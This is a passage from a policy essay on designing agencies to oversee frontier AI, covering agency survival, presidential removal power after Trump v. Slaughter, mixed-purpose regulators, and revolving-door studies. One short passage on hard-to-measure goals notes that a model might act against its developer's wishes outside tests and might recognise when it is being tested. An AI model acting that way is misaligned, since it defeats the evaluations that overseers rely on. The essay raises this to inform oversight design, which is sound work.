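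Applied to AI, this argument favors bodies like New York's Department of Financial Services over a new federal AI agency. But it depends on companies in an industry having roughly the same interests, and frontier AI companies often don't. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models, reported the flaw in Fable that led to the June shutdown. A regulator that oversees only five companies might still learn a good deal if they inform on each other, while one that oversees thousands of banks and insurers might give AI very little attention.

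### How long agencies survive

These arguments depend on the original structure lasting. Lewis (2004) pointed out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that legislators protect an agency because they fear losing an election, but the same election could give their opponents the votes to remove the protection. A new law is harder to pass in the United States than in a country where one party controls parliament and government, but researchers still had to check whether agencies actually last.

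Many people assumed that government agencies last. A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman had found only 27 deaths among 421 US agencies. But Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that appeared and disappeared in between. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted every agency that the government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual, apart from advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

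An agency's death rarely ended its work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it or if its name, location and functions all changed, so renaming alone did not count. By that rule, the AI Safety Institute would probably not count as dead, since it has stayed in the same laboratory agency. His figures therefore miss some of the changes that matter most to enforcement.

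In any given year, an agency was about 67 percent more likely to end if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those that presidents or department heads set up.

Lewis (2004) asked whether agencies protected from the president lasted longer than others. He estimated the chance that an agency would last fifty years, holding its other features constant.

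| Feature of the agency | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years |
|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | Close to 60 percent, against 20 percent for others |
| Regulates | About 48 percent, against 25 percent |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35 percent, against 25 percent |
| Law limits how many members one party may have | More than twice as high as for others |
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
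| Run by a board or commission | About a third as high as for agencies with a single head |

The last row shows that a commission was durable only if it also had fixed terms and limits on party membership. Of the five protections Lewis tested, fixed terms had the least certain result, and only 59 agencies had them. His data also covered just 52 years, so a fifty-year estimate relies heavily on his statistical model.

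CAISI has none of the protections in the table. It has no statute of its own, the administration can remove its director at will, and its budget goes through the usual review. The center could still survive for a long time, but Lewis's results give no reason to expect that it will keep its present purpose.

Lewis thinks protected agencies last longer because their decisions stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. He had to assume this because nobody had a measure of policy that worked across hundreds of agencies. The study establishes that protected agencies last longer, but an agency can survive for decades while its enforcement changes completely.

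### When presidents push

The Interstate Commerce Commission had controlled trucking rates and routes since the 1930s, and both the big trucking firms and the truckers' union liked the arrangement. Rothenberg, in *Presidential Management of the Bureaucracy*, argues that presidents, rather than interest groups, dismantled this system by using their powers over the commission, before Congress closed it. The commission was then nearly a century old and formally independent, and its clientele was well organized.

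As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted the same commission to regulate waterways because he did not trust a cabinet department with the job. "Transportation should be no political football," he told the Senate. As president, Lewis recounts, he complained that transport policy was incoherent and came to favor a single department under his own control.

Fixed terms have often done little to keep presidents from gaining control of an agency. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, whose work Lewis cites, found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Presidents did this by filling seats as they became vacant.

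The broadest test is *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991), which tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years to see whether it changed after politicians intervened. It changed at all seven. Appointing new leaders had more effect than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations.

This study is the best evidence for the rival claim that enforcement depends on who holds power. But Reagan came to office determined to cut regulation, so the study covers an unusually strong push for deregulation. It also compares each agency with its own past, so other events of the time, such as the recession of 1981 and 1982, could account for some of the change.

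The study also does not show whether agencies become alike under the same president. Suppose the Safety Inspectorate postpones 20 releases a year and the Trade Office postpones 4. A new president appoints relaxed leaders to both, and each agency halves its postponements. Wood and Waterman's method would detect a strong response to politics in both agencies. But the Inspectorate would still postpone five times as many releases as the Trade Office, as people who believe in agency character would predict.

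B. Dan Wood used monthly EPA records from 1977 to 1985 to count how often officials monitored air pollution and acted against violators. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, enforcement fell for a while after Reagan's campaign against the agency, but the staff resisted strongly. Reagan's first administrator, Anne Gorsuch, resigned in March 1983 after a fight with Congress over records on toxic waste. The agency kept much of its character, but it needed the protection of a statute, a staff committed to its mission and a House of Representatives hostile to the administration.

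### Trump v. Slaughter

The law on dismissing agency heads changed in June 2026. In 1914, Congress had set up the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, with five members on staggered seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court approved this limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so it did not belong wholly to the president.

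In March 2025 President Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. Her termination letter said that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn. She sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 and overruled the 1935 decision.

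Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counted each of these as executive power. An AI agency that wrote safety rules and fined developers would do much the same. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, dissented, arguing that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

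The Federal Reserve fared better than the FTC. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. On the same day as the FTC ruling, the Court ruled 5 to 4 that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continued (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the Fed's protections, which slightly overstates the ruling. The majority found that the government was unlikely to win on the arguments it had made, and that Cook should have had a chance to respond to the charges. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the ruling did not settle whether Trump could lawfully dismiss her for cause.

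The majority in the Cook case pointed to the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics. A new AI agency would have no such history, so Congress probably could not give it the Fed's protection by copying the Fed's statute.

The Slaughter decision let presidents take control of commissions sooner, though they already won control of most within a few years. The delay had been useful because a commissioner with five years left could vote against the president's wishes or publish a dissent that showed Congress what to investigate. The decision also made limits on party membership much weaker. The FTC's law caps the number of seats one party may hold but does not force a president to fill the others, so he can now dismiss every member from the opposing party and leave their seats empty.

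Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the Court's majority but worried about how much power presidents would now hold. He thought Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take back any of that power.

### What still differs between agencies

Thomas, who wants a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, concludes from the ruling that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one federal supervisor over another. He would choose based on expertise and institutional fit. He is right about formal independence for the federal agencies that legislators are likely to consider. But agencies whose leaders the president can dismiss can still differ in their duties, staff, money and procedures.

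Statutes still limit a president, who can tell an agency's head to enforce the rules leniently but cannot repeal a filing deadline or a developer's duty to report an incident. The Bureau of Industry and Security would issue export licenses under any president, because its authority comes from export law.

Procedures and courts protect written rules better than they protect enforcement. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from scrapping a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the auto safety agency had not given adequate reasons. A president can order an agency to start rewriting its rules, as Trump did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, but the agency has to follow rulemaking procedures and defend the result in court.

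Enforcement has much less protection. Death row prisoners once asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs that states used for lethal injections. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. This is a problem for AI because much of enforcement will involve judging ambiguous test results. Legislators who want strictness to last could write more fixed rules, such as one that automatically postpones a release after a certain test result. But a threshold that is sensible in 2027 may be useless by 2029.

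An agency's staff also stay longer than its leaders, and the EPA's record suggests that they can slow a change of direction. But their jobs may be less secure than they were. The Slaughter ruling did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling's reasoning could also affect job protections for ordinary civil servants.

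Budget independence also gives an agency some protection. In Lewis's data, agencies exempt from White House budget review tended to last longer, and the ruling does not affect that exemption. But an agency head whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to ask Congress for more money than the president wants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through yearly votes in Congress, yet it still reversed course under new leaders.

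Congress could still require a quorum before a commission can act, as it already does for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The Senate could then stop the commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. Congress could also require more than a bare majority for important decisions, so that at least one minority-party member would have to agree. A president could still dismiss that member, but would then lack the votes to act.

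A quorum rule could make AI oversight stricter or looser, depending on whether developers need approval before releasing a model. Where approval is required, as it is in China for many AI services offered to the public, a commission without a quorum would block every release. If developers may instead release a model unless the agency stops them, the same commission couldn't intervene. A quorum rule copied from another agency could therefore have the opposite effect from what its drafters intended.

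*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officers, so it does not let him dismiss state officials such as New York's financial regulator or California's attorney general. These officials face political pressure from governors and voters, but it changes on a different schedule from pressure on federal agencies. A federal law that overrode the state laws would remove these differences.

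Thomas's answer is the SRO's private board, whose members a president could not dismiss. He proposes staggered terms of more than four years, with independent members outnumbering the industry's by two or three. But the government supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget and could veto new board members. Thomas wants the law to limit the subjects on which the supervisor can rewrite rules and to require it to give reasons. Even then, a president who wanted looser rules could appoint a supervisor who refused to approve strict ones.

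## Does an agency's other work weaken its safety enforcement?

Many of the bodies that oversee frontier AI, including the US Commerce Department and the EU's AI Office, also have other duties. Critics often blame such arrangements after a disaster, as they did after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, when the agency regulating offshore drilling also collected revenue from it. There are good theoretical reasons to expect safety to suffer when an agency has mixed purposes. In the broadest statistical test, such agencies did perform worse, but they did no worse at regulation than at their other work.

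### How daily work becomes a mission

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson drew on studies of armies, prisons, schools, regulators and many other bodies to argue that an agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the work on which its success most depends. Front-line staff, whom he called operators, do most of that work. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), operators define the culture by what they do and how they pass on accepted ways of doing it. Managers absorb political shocks, and executives defend the agency's turf.

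An official at the invented Trade Office spends his days solving problems for exporters, so when he gets an ambiguous test result, he does what usually works and calls the company. He can do this while sincerely believing that safety matters.

Lee notes in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that Wilson expected a typical agency to resist new tasks that clash with its culture. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation on regulators with competing duties, quotes Wilson's claim that "conglomerate agencies rarely can develop a sense of mission." Carrigan's example is the Social Security Administration, whose staff saw themselves as advocates for the people who received its payments. When the agency also had to decide who qualified for disability benefits, the new work nearly tore it apart. The same could happen to an agency whose staff are used to helping technology companies,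 and it might do badly at both safety enforcement and the work it used to do well.

Wilson thought that organization did more than money, clients or legal arrangements to explain why some agencies succeed. This is nearly the opposite of the rival claim that the statute, the budget and the party in power decide how an agency enforces the law. But Wilson was explaining why agencies succeed, not how strictly they enforce the law. He also argued from cases, which can show that an added duty sometimes goes wrong but not how often.

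### Why visible work crowds out the rest

Economists reached a similar conclusion without using culture as an explanation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought the bonuses would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests covered.

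In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only an imperfect measure of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured result. The bonus makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants extra pay for bearing that risk. The best contract therefore maximizes

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

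given that the worker will choose whatever efforts pay best. Here t is the list of efforts, B is their value to the employer, C is their cost to the worker and α is the list of bonus rates. Σ describes the errors in measurement, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk.

When an employer can't measure a task well, a large bonus for it is expensive, so the bonus has to be small. But if the bonus for another task stays large, the worker will shift effort to that task. The employer does better to cut both bonuses, and sometimes to pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that when two workers divide the tasks, one should get the easily measured tasks and the other the rest, so that the second worker isn't tempted to neglect the hard-to-measure tasks.

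*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applied this reasoning to government agencies. Congress cannot pay an agency a bonus, but it can hold unpleasant hearings, change the budget and add or remove duties. The president can dismiss appointees. If Congress and the president judge an agency by what they can see, it will do too little on any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easily measured one.

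An agency's other work does not always weaken its safety enforcement. If foreign buyers trusted American AI more because a trade office had tested it, strict testing would also help the office promote exports. Officials who put safety and promotion in one agency usually hope for something like this. It is plausible for ordinary defects that customers would notice, but less so for a flaw whose discovery would delay a release.

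Biber argues that even an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants can neglect its less visible goal when Congress cannot be sure of the agency's motives and has to judge it by results. Rules against officials taking industry jobs would not solve this problem, because it can arise without anyone in the agency favoring the industry.

Wilson gives the example of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings. These were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug dealing and organized crime, and drug cases also carried a greater risk of scandal and corruption.

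Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. Congress created it to protect water supplies and produce timber, then in 1960 and 1976 told it to also look after wildlife, recreation and scenery. Timber is easy to count, and the agency judged its field staff by whether they met their cutting quotas. By contrast, one researcher estimated in the 1980s that tracking a single major bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. The agency was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which lives in old forests, and logging reached record levels in the 1980s.

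The Forest Service may simply have done what its political overseers wanted, whatever the statutes said. The Reagan administration and members of Congress from timber districts were pressing for more logging, and timber sales supplied part of the agency's budget. Biber accepts that this pressure mattered, but he argues that the agency's recruitment of professional foresters and its reluctance to collect wildlife data point to a cause inside the agency too.

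### An illustration with 100 staff

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency has 100 staff, of whom e₁ promote the AI industry and e₂ enforce safety rules. Each job's results equal the square root of the number of people doing it, so each additional person achieves a little less than the one before. Congress sees more of the results of promotion than of safety, so a unit of promotion counts for 0.8 in its eyes and a unit of safety for 0.4. The agency's head has no bias toward industry. She wants the agency to look successful, so she maximizes

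0.8√e₁ + 0.4√e₂.

She moves people between the jobs until one more person would add the same visible success in either. That happens when 0.8/(2√e₁) = 0.4/(2√e₂), so e₁ is four times e₂. She puts 80 people on promotion and 20 on safety. The promotion results are √80, or about 8.9, and the safety results are √20, or about 4.5.

Suppose Congress values both jobs equally and gives 50 people to a separate safety agency. The agency's safety output is √50, or about 7.1, which is 58 percent more than before. The 50 people left in promotion also produce about 7.1, which is 21 percent less than before.

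The best argument for a single agency is that its staff can share what they know. For example, promotion staff hear early which companies are training new models, and safety staff could use that information. If sharing made each safety worker k times as productive, the combined agency's 20 safety staff would outperform the separate agency's 50 only if k√20 were greater than √50. That requires k to exceed 1.58, which is a lot to expect from working in the same agency. This figure assumes that the head keeps only 20 people on safety. If Congress could see the extra safety results, the head would gain by moving more people into that work, and a k of about 1.3 would be enough.

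Most of the separate agency's advantage comes from having 50 people rather than from being separate. If Congress gave it only 20, it would produce the same 4.5 as before. Congress could easily do this, because its members cannot see safety results any better when they vote on a budget than when they judge an agency's head. A law that reserved 50 posts for safety inside the combined agency would work as well as a split, as long as the head could not quietly give those people other work.

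Real agency heads are also less free than the one in the example. *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an extract from Wilson's book, lists as one constraint on public agencies that their managers cannot allocate staff and money as they prefer. A real agency would probably reach a lopsided split slowly, by filling vacancies in one division and leaving them open in the other.

### Which AI safety goals are hard to measure

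An agency that promotes AI can count new data centers, investment, exports and jobs within months. Biber gives three reasons why other goals are harder to measure, and all three apply to AI safety.

Current techniques can't settle some questions about what a model can or would do. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because a better prompt or a more patient attacker might have succeeded. It is even harder to tell whether a model would act against its developer's wishes in situations unlike the tests, especially if the model can recognize a test.

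Other goals depend on value judgments. Better data could show how many harmless requests Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocks, but not how many it is acceptable to block to prevent one attack.

To find out whether a model helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, an agency would need volunteers, laboratories and months of work, and the developer might release a successor before the results came in.

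Some parts of AI oversight are easy to measure, such as whether a developer published its safety framework, reported an incident on time or completed its annual audit. Even an agency that works only on safety could focus on these and neglect the parts that are harder to measure, so separating safety from promotion would not fix the problem. New York's new office, for example, might become very good at enforcing deadlines while learning little about whether the models behind the reports are dangerous.

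An agency could avoid the problem by inventing better measures. Biber thinks many will not, because their staff joined to pursue the main mission, trained in a profession built around it, and have long been in the habit of ignoring other goals. This is one argument for keeping AI testing at NIST, the measurement agency that houses CAISSI. NIST's staff invent measures as part of their job, so work on better safety tests would not conflict with their mission.

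### A test on 144 agencies

Before Carrigan's dissertation, most evidence on mixed-purpose regulators came from case studies, which tend to focus on agencies that have failed. Carrigan used grades from the White House budget office, which rated almost every federal program between 2002 and 2008. He took only the part of each grade that measured whether the program achieved its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He combined the scores of 1,062 programs into averages for 144 agencies, giving more weight to programs with larger budgets. An agency counted as mixed-purpose if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one non-regulatory program.

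| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both of these groups together | 106 | 56.9 |
| Mixed-purpose | 38 | 47.9 |
| Regulatory programs of mixed-purpose agencies | 38 | 49.0 |
| Other programs of mixed-purpose agencies | 38 | 48.2 |

Mixed-purpose agencies scored 9 points lower than the rest. If the two groups were really alike, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for funding and for how liberal or conservative experts considered each agency, and also when he instead controlled for each agency's department. Having several jobs was not enough to explain the result, because agencies that combined grants, loans or research with other work did not score significantly lower than the rest. Agencies that combined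 direct services to the public with other work did score significantly lower.

The last two rows are evidence against the claim that safety in particular suffers. If agencies were sacrificing regulation to their other work, the other work should have scored better, but the two scores were almost the same. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did not do noticeably better or worse. The regulatory programs of mixed-purpose agencies did score about 14 points below those of agencies that only regulate, but only 11 agencies were in the latter group. The simplest reading is that mixed-purpose agencies tend to do everything less well.

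Carrigan suspected that staff at mixed-purpose agencies were less sure what they were supposed to achieve. In a federal survey, 29 percent of employees at these agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent at other agencies. This difference explained part of the gap in performance, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

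The scores have serious limits as evidence of strictness. They record whether a program met its goals, and the agency helped choose those goals. A licensing office that promised quick approvals and delivered them would have scored well. The budget office also graded conservative agencies more leniently. A difference in political leaning as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments changed the score by about 11 points, more than the whole effect of mixing purposes. Carrigan controlled for this, but a bias that large makes the grades less trustworthy.

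The test is also poorly suited to finding the neglect that Biber describes. The examiners graded programs against stated goals, so they would have noticed a shortage of inspections more easily than a drop in how carefully inspectors looked. The similar scores are therefore only weak evidence against Biber's view.

Carrigan also had only one snapshot of each agency, so he could not compare agencies before and after their duties changed. This makes it hard to tell whether having several duties causes worse performance. He points out that if the government had been breaking up failing mixed-purpose agencies, the survivors would look better than they should, and the true gap between mixed-purpose and other agencies would be larger. But legislators may also give several duties to agencies whose field is already hard to regulate, which would make the gap look too large.

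*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. By that standard, the Commerce Department has a real conflict over AI, since its officials promote and restrain the same American developers. The EU's AI Office has less of one, since the firms it restrains are mostly American. New York's Department of Financial Services has almost none, since promoting AI companies isn't part of its job.

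### When two jobs belong together

Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate regulation from other work. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered whether the Federal Reserve should keep supervising banks while also setting interest rates. Critics said the Fed might hide its own policy mistakes by going easy on struggling banks. Ben Bernanke, its chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, replied that close contact with banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed as a central bank. Congress left the Fed in charge of supervising banks and created a new vice chair position to give supervision more weight.

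*Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2018) models the same tradeoff mathematically. An agency with two missions performs worse because its staff are unsure which matters more, but a single agency can still do better than two if the missions need close coordination. In the model, coordination becomes more important just when the uncertainty does the most damage, so even the worst confusion inside an agency is not by itself a good reason to break it up.

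A stranger result is that when an agency is wrong about which mission politicians value more, keeping it unsure can be better than leaving it confident. This is probably because a Trade Office convinced that Congress cares only about exports would put nearly everyone on exports, while one with doubts would keep some people on safety in case Congress cares about that too.

Lee agrees that a narrow mission makes an agency more focused and expert, but he objects to single-mission agencies because of their effect on the government as a whole. If every agency sticks to its core mission, some problems will belong to no agency, and agencies whose work overlaps will waste money on duplication or on negotiating with each other. Frontier AI is unusually exposed to these problems because one model can write malware, give advice on poisons and handle bank customers. Three focused agencies might each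 examine one of these uses, or each might assume that another agency was responsible.

None of these arguments is evidence that combined agencies are strict. Carrigan and Lee show that a combined agency can be the better choice overall, though sometimes with weaker enforcement.

### Protecting the weaker goal without a split

Biber thinks splitting an agency is often impractical. He says it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. He describes several other ways to protect a goal that an agency neglects.

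Congress can take a decision back from an agency. In the decades before the Wilderness Act of 1964, the Forest Service set aside wilderness areas and then reopened some to logging as timber became more valuable. The Act gave Congress alone the power to add or remove such areas. This works for a few large choices that seldom change. Congress could forbid a particular use of AI in the same way, but it could not rule on every new model.

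A law can also make an agency study a goal it neglects. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of their major projects, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Agencies that had mostly hired engineers or foresters had to hire biologists, some of whom gradually changed how their colleagues thought. In other agencies, managers kept the biologists away from important decisions or paid outside consultants to write the reports. Scholars still dispute how much the law achieved, and it seems to have worked best where courts or the public also pushed for change. A similar law for AI might require the Trade Office to publish a safety assessment before it allowed a doubtful release.

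Another option, which Biber calls the "agency as lobbyist," is for one agency to advise another that makes the decisions. In 1986, Congress told the regulator that licenses hydroelectric dams to take comments from wildlife agencies more seriously. The legal scholars J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the regulator then attached more environmental conditions to its licenses. But an agency can ignore advice, and officials may tire of criticizing colleagues to no effect. CAISSI would be in roughly the wildlife agencies' position if another body made the decisions about frontier models. Its test results would count for more if that body had to answer them in writing.

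A stronger version gives the second agency's findings legal force. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service can find that another agency's project would threaten a species' survival, and private citizens can sue if officials do not apply the law. The law did much to change the Forest Service. After lawsuits over the spotted owl, logging in the national forests fell sharply and the agency spent more on wildlife. Biber considers this the most effective tool because it does not depend on Congress or the president to keep watch. Citizens' lawsuits might achieve less for AI because outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model as they can a forest.

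Giving several agencies a veto can also stall decisions. The port of Oakland, California, wanted to dredge San Francisco Bay so that it could expand. Several agencies had to approve the work, each with a single goal, and years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether or how the port could dredge. A developer that needed separate permission from a cybersecurity agency, a biosecurity agency and a consumer agency could get stuck in the same way, even if all three did their jobs well.

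## Does it matter whom an agency hires?

In the 1970s, federal agencies hired biologists to assess environmental effects. The biologists changed how some of those agencies worked but had little influence in others. So staffing can affect how strict an agency is, in at least three ways. Training shapes which problems officials notice. Officials who hope for a better-paid job in industry may treat the firms that could hire them differently. And an agency with too few capable people has to accept much of what firms tell it, even if its staff want to be strict.

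This matters for AI because most people who can test a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one, or could easily get a job at one.

### Lawyers, economists and engineers

In *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980), Robert Katzmann described a long disagreement between lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission. The lawyers wanted trial experience, which private law firms value, so many of them preferred simple cases that would reach court quickly. The economists preferred big cases against industries with little competition. Those cases could save consumers more money but might take years. The commission's enforcement depended partly on which profession had more influence.

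The same would probably happen with the hypothetical model that broke into a simulated network in 3 of 20 attempts. An engineer would want to know whether the stray password explains two of the successes, and would repeat the test. A lawyer would ask whether the file shows reasonable grounds for suspicion that would survive an appeal. An economist would weigh three weeks' delay against the chance and size of the harm. None of them is always the strictest. The lawyer might stop this release because 15 percent is above the developer's own warning line, then approve a model that worries the engineer for reasons no rule mentions.

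Officials also pick up attitudes on the job. An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, argues that lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, absorb defense lawyers' dislike of shareholder lawsuits because they deal with defense lawyers constantly and hardly ever meet the lawyers who bring those suits. AI testers similarly talk to developers' engineers, sometimes daily, and rarely meet anyone a model has harmed.

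A regulator's former employer can also bias their work. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied the SEC staff who review companies' financial statements, and one of them describes the results in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight*. A reviewer who once worked for the accounting firm Deloitte is less likely to find an error in accounts that Deloitte audited, even when the reviewer has nothing to gain personally. The bias fades with years at the agency.

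### What is a future employer paying for?

People call the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates the revolving door. It is common in finance. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a finding that 31 percent of 994 listed firms had a former regulator as a director or senior executive.

One account is that officials go easy on firms they might want to work for, without needing to make a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that an official can see how a firm has treated friendly regulators before, which leaves investigators no evidence of a deal.

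In the rival account, firms hire former officials for their skill. An official who wants such a job should then enforce the rules strictly, since handling a difficult case well is the best way to show that skill. In another version, officials favor complicated rules because firms will later pay someone who understands them. The agency would then be strict but not necessarily good, which is what people who fear an overbearing AI regulator expect.

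The accounts differ over what the employer wants from the hire. A developer that hires a tester from a hypothetical Safety Inspectorate might want access to her friends there, or it might want someone who can find flaws before the Inspectorate does.

### Patent examiners

The best evidence for favoritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

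Examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. That alone could mean that a firm files good applications and then hires an examiner who appreciates them. But the office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick the easy ones. They were also 6.2 to 11 percent more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, which were plausible employers too for someone who wanted to live there. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

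Tabakovic and Wollmann then used the location of each examiner's university, which was settled long before any patent decision. Examiners who left tended to take jobs near where they had studied, and they had been more generous to firms there. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. Later patents cited the favored patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the favored patents were worse.

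### Lawyers at the SEC

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) points the other way. It traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

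On average, SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won somewhat larger damages than their colleagues and were otherwise about as tough. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been clearly tougher. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialization, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28 percent higher damages in their SEC cases, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

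There were also some signs of favoritism. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, contacts may have mattered more than skill.

The study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. An official who wanted to do a firm a favor could more easily drop an investigation early, when nobody outside would know. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached court. The gap is serious for AI, where many important decisions will be choices to do nothing, such as the Trade Office's decision to accept an explanation by phone.

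### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 online résumés of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was harsh, and more people joined the agencies too. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left at those times. The pattern fits the idea that people join the agencies to learn the rules and then sell what they know. But harsh enforcement could also make banks more eager to hire anyone who understands the regulator, whether that person had been strict or lenient, and overall flows cannot show whether particular officials did favors.

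The résumés also show that agencies have trouble keeping people. About 88 percent of those who began working in regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who began two decades later. The best educated left soonest, and departures rose when the economy was booming. An AI overseer would be hiring during a boom in the AI industry.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) used executives' careers from 2001 to 2015 to study firms that hired a former regulator. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share price movements fell by about 7.5 percent of their average. Firms also borrowed less relative to their size. Neither happened when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. They found little sign of lighter fines in the two years before or after the hire, though they could see only enforcement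 that became public, and concluded that any trading of favors was "not flagrant." Their results suggest that firms often hire regulators to fix problems, perhaps because the agency has told them to.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues compared different lawyers with one another. An ambitious official could work harder than her colleagues overall and still go easy on the firm she hopes to join. The first comparison would show only her leniency, and the second only her extra effort.

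The jobs differ too. A generous patent examiner directly helps the law firm that may hire her. An SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages hurts the accused company, but the law firm defending it still gets its fee and may be impressed. Patent examiners also get less scrutiny. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the senior sign-off on junior examiners' decisions as mostly a rubber stamp, whereas an SEC case goes through a court and is often covered in the newspapers.

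An AI tester's work looks more like the examiner's. She makes a technical judgment that few people can check, often in private, about a product whose maker might later hire her. Tabakovic and Wollmann's examiners favored a few firms among many. But if frontier AI has only five or so large employers, an official who was lenient towards all her possible employers would be lenient towards the whole industry.

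Developers have a reason to prefer strict testers, though, since their own safety teams need people who find flaws. No study has yet tracked AI testers from government to industry, so how much this offsets the temptation is unknown.

### The people at the AI overseers

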